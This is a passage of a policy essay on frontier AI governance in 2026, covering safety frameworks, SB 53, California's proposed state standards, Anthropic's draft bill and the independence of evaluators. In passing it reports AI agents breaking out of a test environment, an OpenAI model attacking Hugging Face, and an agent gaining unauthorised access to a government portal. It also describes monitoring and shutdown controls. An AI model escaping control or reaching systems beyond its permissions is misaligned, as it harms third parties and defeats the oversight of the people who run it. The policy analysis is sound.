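In a comment under Karnofsky's post, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it had bound itself in advance so that it could not give in to temptation later. He said employees also told him to hold Anthropic to this commitment. Karnofsky replies in his post that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its text included a warning about this. He also concedes that it was easy to get the wrong impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for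 that".

Mowshowitz makes the broader criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. He still credits the company for its honesty, because he thinks openly withdrawing a commitment shows more integrity than quietly breaking it later or changing it just before a release.

That is the best defence of version 3.0. The new policy gives readers a more accurate idea of what Anthropic will do than the old one did. The risk reports could also be useful, because critics can argue with the company's reasoning even when it concludes that a model is safe enough. But the case is bad evidence that frameworks constrain developers. Anthropic kept the pause commitment for more than two years without it visibly stopping a model, then dropped it because following it might become too burdensome.

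Together with the decisions about safeguards, this suggests that frameworks influence how companies release models more than whether they release them. Anthropic built the ASL-3 classifiers, and OpenAI built its monitors and identity checks. These requirements cost money but let the company keep selling. A requirement to stop could make a company fall behind its competitors, and companies have been much less willing to be bound by one.

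### A delay that no rule required

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

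Anthropic probably gave up a lot by delaying. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could decide who is ahead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

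But the delay is poor evidence that the framework constrained Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company had adopted the higher standard only "recently", so it chose the standard and the delay at about the same time. The decision also had benefits apart from meeting the standard. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, and Amodei had been publicly urging the industry to slow down since September, so a delay at his own company made him more credible.

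The episode helps Karnofsky's case in one way, since it shows that a company without a firm pause commitment may still pause. But it also weakens the competitive argument for dropping that commitment, because Anthropic evidently thought a limited delay was worthwhile even though others could keep training. The old policy might have required a much longer delay, lasting until the safeguards were ready, but Anthropic could still have promised to wait for a fixed period.

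Management can reverse a choice like this as easily as it made it. If a competitor had released a much stronger model in December, the policy would not have required Anthropic to wait until January.

### New rules at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and involve outside organisations. It wanted "a broader approach" that would cover training as well as release. In July, according to Constantin, OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework. The company described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing.

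In late October the version from April 2025 still applied, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI seems not to have published a replacement by the end of November. So far it has kept the old thresholds through its first Critical models, and has added new rules in blog posts:

- From August, monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol.
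- In September, OpenAI called for the safety documentation described earlier, and was still working on a framework to turn such practices into formal rules.
- In November, it wrote that frontier training should take place with no live internet access. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.
- A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models are meant to stop as well.

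Some of these rules are more precise than anything in the framework. An investigator with OpenAI's logs could check whether a model stopped within 35 seconds, but two reasonable investigators could disagree about whether a safeguard "sufficiently" reduced a risk. The rules also cover training and testing inside the company, and the July attack began during a test.

California can enforce the 30-minute rule directly if OpenAI includes it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. OpenAI could more easily abandon a rule that appears only in a blog post. It could add the new rules to its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with such legal duties in mind.

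All of this followed the attack on Hugging Face. Incidents, rather than OpenAI's framework, mostly explain the pauses. But a company cannot rely on incidents to reveal every danger, because the first serious incident with a biological weapon could kill a great many people. A better test of whether the new rules constrain OpenAI will come when one of them requires it to stop a model that has not yet caused an incident.

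### Which records would settle a case

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) found only limited evidence that frameworks are effective in practice. Their effect is hard to measure because there are few frontier developers, and nobody has randomly assigned frameworks to some of them. The leading companies also adopted frameworks while their models, their security and the law were all changing, so a simple comparison of their conduct before and after would reveal little about the frameworks' effect.

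Comparisons within a company are more promising. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day but with different safeguards. More cases like this would help, especially if the models were close to a threshold and almost equally capable, because a large difference in safeguards would then be hard to explain without the framework's rule.

For a single decision, the best evidence would be a company's internal records. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, an investigator would want to see:

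- the release schedule from before the safety tests, with any later changes
- the test results, including those that staff discarded or repeated
- the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the executives' reply
- messages about competitors, investigators, customers and the press from the same weeks
- drafts of the safety standard, with dates.

Suppose the schedule gave a release date in early October, the product team wanted to keep it, and the Safety Advisory Group objected because the model had failed a standard from August. If the executives then cancelled the release and gave that failure as their reason, this would be strong evidence that the standard constrained their decision. The standard would have made little difference if the product team had already abandoned the date because training was on hold, or if the executives had mainly discussed the subpoena.

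Records can also mislead, because executives who expect a lawsuit may write minutes that cite the safety standard whatever their real motives. The early schedule is therefore important evidence. Staff wrote it before they knew the test results, so it shows what the company intended to do if nothing stopped it.

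## Who should write the standards and who should check them

An investigator needs the authority to demand records like these and a standard to judge them against. Under SB 53, the developer writes the standard and keeps most of the records. California's legislature chose this arrangement deliberately, and there is a serious argument for it. But in the second half of 2026, California's advisers, the Australian government and Anthropic all proposed changing parts of it.

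### The argument for developers' own frameworks

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill. In his veto message, which a California Assembly committee analysis quotes, he wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The legislature wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations.

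The experts called their approach "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials get the power to check what the developers claim. Scott Singer and twelve co-authors defend this approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The argument for resting law on developers' frameworks has four premises:

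- Developers know more about their models than officials do.
- The technology changes too quickly for detailed rules.
- Published frameworks give lawmakers evidence for better rules later.
- A law that makes companies follow their frameworks turns promises into duties.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report, has also defended laws that leave the content to developers. He now works at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Both contributed to the report before they changed jobs. These moves are no reason to reject the argument, but they show how few experts in this field stay independent of the companies for long.

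### Developers' knowledge

OpenAI's engineers know how they trained Astra, which jailbreaks worked on it last month, and what its monitors tend to miss. A state official who wanted to write a test for Astra would have to get this information from them.

Expertise about a model's dangers does not settle how much danger other people should have to accept. Suppose a company's scientists estimate that a new model has a 5 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic within a year. They may be the best people to make that estimate, but the people who might catch the disease have at least as much right to decide whether 5 percent is acceptable. Similarly, a drug company knows its own drug better than anyone else, but a regulator usually decides whether the company may sell it.

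Defenders can reply that an official who doesn't understand the models will set a foolish limit, or one that nobody can measure. That is a good reason to involve developers in designing the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the pass mark, especially since OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face.

### The speed of the technology

A legislature that listed required safety tests in 2023 would probably have been thinking about chatbots, and few of its tests would have caught hundreds of agents breaking out of a test environment together. The Carnegie report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

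Some duties, however, don't depend on how a model works, so they remain useful as the technology changes. For example, a company should be able to shut down its models and should tell the government when one of them breaks into someone else's computers. A legislature can put duties like these in a statute and let an agency update the technical details.

Agencies are slow too. NIST took more than two years to produce its framework after Congress asked for it, and had no power to enforce it. Several of the EU's harmonised standards are still unfinished. So there is good evidence against writing detailed tests into law, or even waiting for an agency to write them all.

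But slow lawmaking also makes it risky to wait for more evidence. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for stronger AI rules, points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that an ordinary California law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. He thinks AI systems might be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by summer 2027. His forecast may well be wrong, but if it is right, a legislature that waited to find out could not respond in time.

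### Evidence for later rules

Singer and his co-authors present SB 53 largely as a way to gather evidence, and the law has produced some. If OpenAI had not published a framework that promised risk tiers, the Midas Project could not have pointed out that the company's system cards lacked them.

But the most important evidence of 2026 came from OpenAI's choice to publish what it knew about the attack on Hugging Face, which fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Officials may learn little even from incidents that are reported. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. A company that deleted its agents' activity logs after 30 days could file its incident report on time and have almost nothing left for an investigator to examine.

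Supporters can answer that the legislature can fix these gaps. The Carnegie paper itself says that California should make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject. But legislators who rely on a law to gather evidence need to require the right evidence from the start, and SB 53 did not reliably obtain it in its first year.

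### Promises with legal force

Since SB 53, a company that breaks its framework risks a penalty as well as bad publicity. The obvious objection is that a weakly worded framework creates only a weak duty, as Dogwood's use of "may" showed.

The legislature also enacted less verification than it had first planned. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but this requirement was removed to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry had lobbied to weaken the bill.

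The political defense of SB 53 is that a modest law other states can improve may do more good than a strict one that a governor vetoes. SB 1047 would have required more but never became law, while SB 53 passed and helped inspire laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law restored the audit requirement that SB 53 left out. This supports SB 53 as a first step, but the argument gets weaker the longer a state goes without strengthening its law.

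### Drift towards the weakest promise

Critics of letting developers write their own rules expect those rules to drift towards the weakest set. Suppose Cedar promises to run ten tests on every model and Dogwood promises two. Cedar spends more, releases its models later, and gives the attorney general more promises to enforce. It therefore has a reason to cut its list to match Dogwood's, and the law allows it to.

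xAI's switch from "would" to "may" fits this prediction, and so does Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, for which it cited competition. But Microsoft added loss of control to its framework after new laws passed, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring rules after the attack on Hugging Face. Companies seem to add commitments after a law or an incident, and to loosen those that could delay a release.

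Competition could in principle raise standards, because a bank, for example, might pay more for a model from a careful developer. But the bank would have to know which developers were careful, and the ambiguous promises in current frameworks make that difficult.

A common minimum would remove part of the problem, since Cedar could not save money by dropping a test that every competitor also had to run. But careful companies can lower their own standards to the legal minimum, as Microsoft's less frequent reviews suggest, so someone has to keep raising it.

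### California's plan for state standards

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations that would make the state responsible for this minimum. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards, and that independent testers should check companies during training, development and deployment. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies legal systems for AI.

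Dogwood would find this system much harder to satisfy than SB 53. If the state's standard required a test for biological risk, Dogwood could not avoid the test by writing "may" in its own framework. A state-licensed evaluator would have access to Dogwood's staff and information, and would give the state its unredacted findings. Dogwood would also have to prove that it met the standard. If it could not, according to Wiblin, a court could forbid further model development until it did.

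The plan would also let officials order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what had gone wrong.

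Companies would have to report any loss of control, even one that hurt nobody, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would become reportable. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two. Companies would also have to tell the state every quarter how much of their computing power they gave to AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share.

A governor might abuse a shutdown power to punish a company that had criticised him, or use it in a panic after a minor incident. Court review and the rule about least restrictive measures would limit this risk, though a company might lose days of business before a judge heard its case. The power would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the new rules in court on free speech and due process grounds, and to argue that California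 is regulating activity beyond its borders.

State authorship doesn't guarantee a strict standard either. The legislature that would have to pass these rules removed audits from SB 53. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, welcomed the plan, but Wiblin noticed that Becerra's statement left out the cap on computing power for AI research.

None of the plan was law at the start of December, and the legislature was due back on 7 December. Making a new law effective immediately would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. Becerra could instead call a special session, where a law passed by a simple majority would take effect about three months after the session ended.

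### Rules for the people who check

California has passed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ the people who test AI systems. It became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and integrity. In the 2025 version that a California Senate committee analysed, the state had until 1 January 2027 to let auditors enrol and the public report auditors' misconduct. Governor Newsom later ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws.

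These laws may make auditors better and easier to find, but they do not require a developer to hire one. The November plan would add that requirement. The state would also license the verification organisations and revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical skill.

### A private body under public oversight

Someone other than government or the developers could write the standards. In the United States, a private organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, recognises those rules and can step in if it thinks they are inadequate. Private firms audit the companies' accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors.

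For AI, a private body of engineers from developers, testing organisations and universities might write the tests. A public agency would approve the tests or send them back, and would inspect the evaluators who used them. This would draw on developers' knowledge without letting any developer assess its own work. The private body could also revise a test in months, without waiting for a legislature.

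California has considered a similar approach, but with the state writing the standards. An Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 813 that would have created a state commission to write and publish them. The November plan also cites the work of Guidelight AI Standards, a group that has drafted possible standards for developers, so outsiders may write much of the text even if the state adopts it.

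The comparison with accounting has limits, because AI experts do not yet agree which risks matter most. Accountants argue about when a company should record a sale, but they agree that sales matter and can count them. Financial audits can also fail. The energy company Enron hid large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts while earning high consulting fees from Enron. Congress created the board that inspects auditors after Enron and other companies collapsed.

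### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wants outside evaluators too, but it would leave the frameworks to developers and give the final decision to a judge. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, each developer would write a safety framework, publish reports on new models and report critical incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess the developer and its models.

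An evaluator who found an "imminent" risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. To halt the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster as large as those SB 53 covers, with over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The disaster would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

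A good reason to involve a judge is that an official might suspend a model because it is dangerous or because the president dislikes the company, and a court can ask for evidence. Anthropic has had conflicts with the government. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and that in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

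But the draft would also prohibit every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The June suspension supports his point, since officials might have needed a court order for it under the draft.

The word "imminent" would cause trouble too. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen may be on sale for months before anyone misuses it. Officials could probably prove that such a model was dangerous, but they would struggle to prove that a particular disaster was about to happen.

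The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law", states should keep full authority to legislate, so the dispute is partly about whether this bill is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the competing House bill.

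Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the policy paper behind the draft bill would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The spending test may be an improvement on California's SB 53 because it would cover a rich start-up with no revenue, which SB 53 excuses from writing a framework.

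After the criticism, Anthropic promised on 20 October to revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Two weeks later, the law firm Baker Botts was still describing the original terms.

Congress is unlikely to pass any strong version soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need many Republicans.

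### Australia and the White House accord

Australia's government plans to combine state standards with developers' own frameworks. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that it acted after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that developers of the most advanced models would have to:

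- keep their models secure, both while building them and after release
- look for serious risks and manage them
- let independent evaluators examine their models
- report significant incidents to the government quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties. The last duty could slow the drift that critics worry about, since a developer could not keep an old practice just because its framework still allowed it. But the government has not yet published a bill, set penalties or settled exactly which companies the law would cover. It expects to introduce legislation in early 2027.

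The Trump administration has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could give a board bad news that executives would prefer to soften. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore the auditor without breaking the law. In late November, Tam's *United States* still described the federal approach as largely voluntary, and none of the competing bills in Congress had passed.

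| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who else can stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general | Nobody, under this law | In force |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state, but only for auditors | Auditors, if a developer hires them | Nobody | Signed |
| California's November plan | The state | Evaluators with a state licence | State officials in an emergency, or a court | Recommendations |
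| Accounting model | A private body under a regulator | Audit firms that a regulator inspects | Depends on the regulator's powers | Not in use for AI |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer | Evaluators registered with the government | A federal judge, at the government's request | Draft, with changes promised |
| Australia's plan | The government, alongside developers' frameworks | Independent evaluators and a new regulator | Not yet announced | Bill expected in early 2027 |
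| White House accord | The company | An outside auditor | Nobody | Signed, voluntary |

### Access for evaluators

Almost all of these arrangements rely on outsiders to check the company's work. An evaluator who receives only a finished model can try to break its safeguards, as Britain's AISI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, but cannot tell whether staff ran a test four times and reported only the last result, or whether the company planned the release date before testing began. To find out, the evaluator needs internal records, conversations with staff and access while the company is still training the model.

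Embedded evaluators are meant to have this kind of access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. That month more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

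It is unclear whether either company had evaluators in place by early December. A few weeks after California published its plan, Wiblin still described embedding as something the two chief executives had called for. An embedded evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or who can attend only the meetings that managers choose, will not see much more than an outsider does. If she can report directly to a regulator, she could raise a problem before the release.

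### Independence from the client

An evaluator can be honest and still go easy on a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

Suppose two evaluators test Fir's new model and find the same weakness, which one calls a serious failure and the other calls an area for improvement. Fir hires the second evaluator again the next year, and the first loses income and the chance to study the newest models. Even without bribes, the gentler evaluators will get more of the work over several years.

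Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, but Fir could still choose its evaluator. California's advisers suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, which would address the source of the pressure Saurous described. The state could also collect the fees and pay the evaluators itself.

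If the state assigned evaluators, Fir might get one who knew little about its kind of model, and officials could play favourites. There are also too few qualified evaluators to examine every major developer in depth, so at first the state might keep assigning the same few organisations. Evaluators embedded with a developer may start to see its engineers' deadlines as their own after sharing an office with them for a year, though regular rotation would help.

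### A standard worth checking

An independent evaluator with full access could still issue a useless certificate if she checked Dogwood only against its own loose framework. Even a well-meant standard may measure the wrong thing. A biology quiz might show that a model can recall textbook facts but not whether it can help a novice when an experiment fails. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. The center still thinks outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks.

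Regulators could start with requirements that need no new science. An evaluator can order a practice shutdown and time it. The evaluator can also check whether the company keeps its agents' logs, whether staff reported any escape by an agent on time, and whether the people who approved a release had seen the unfavourable test results.

The hardest judgements would remain, such as whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a pathogen. California's plan would make the company prove that it meets the standard, which is sensible because the company has most of the evidence. But this works only if someone can decide how much proof is enough. If the state's officials cannot tell a strong safety argument from one that is merely long or well written, companies with weak arguments will pass. California would therefore have to hire people who can evaluate the evidence themselves, which Wiblin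 warns will take time and require money in the state's next budget.
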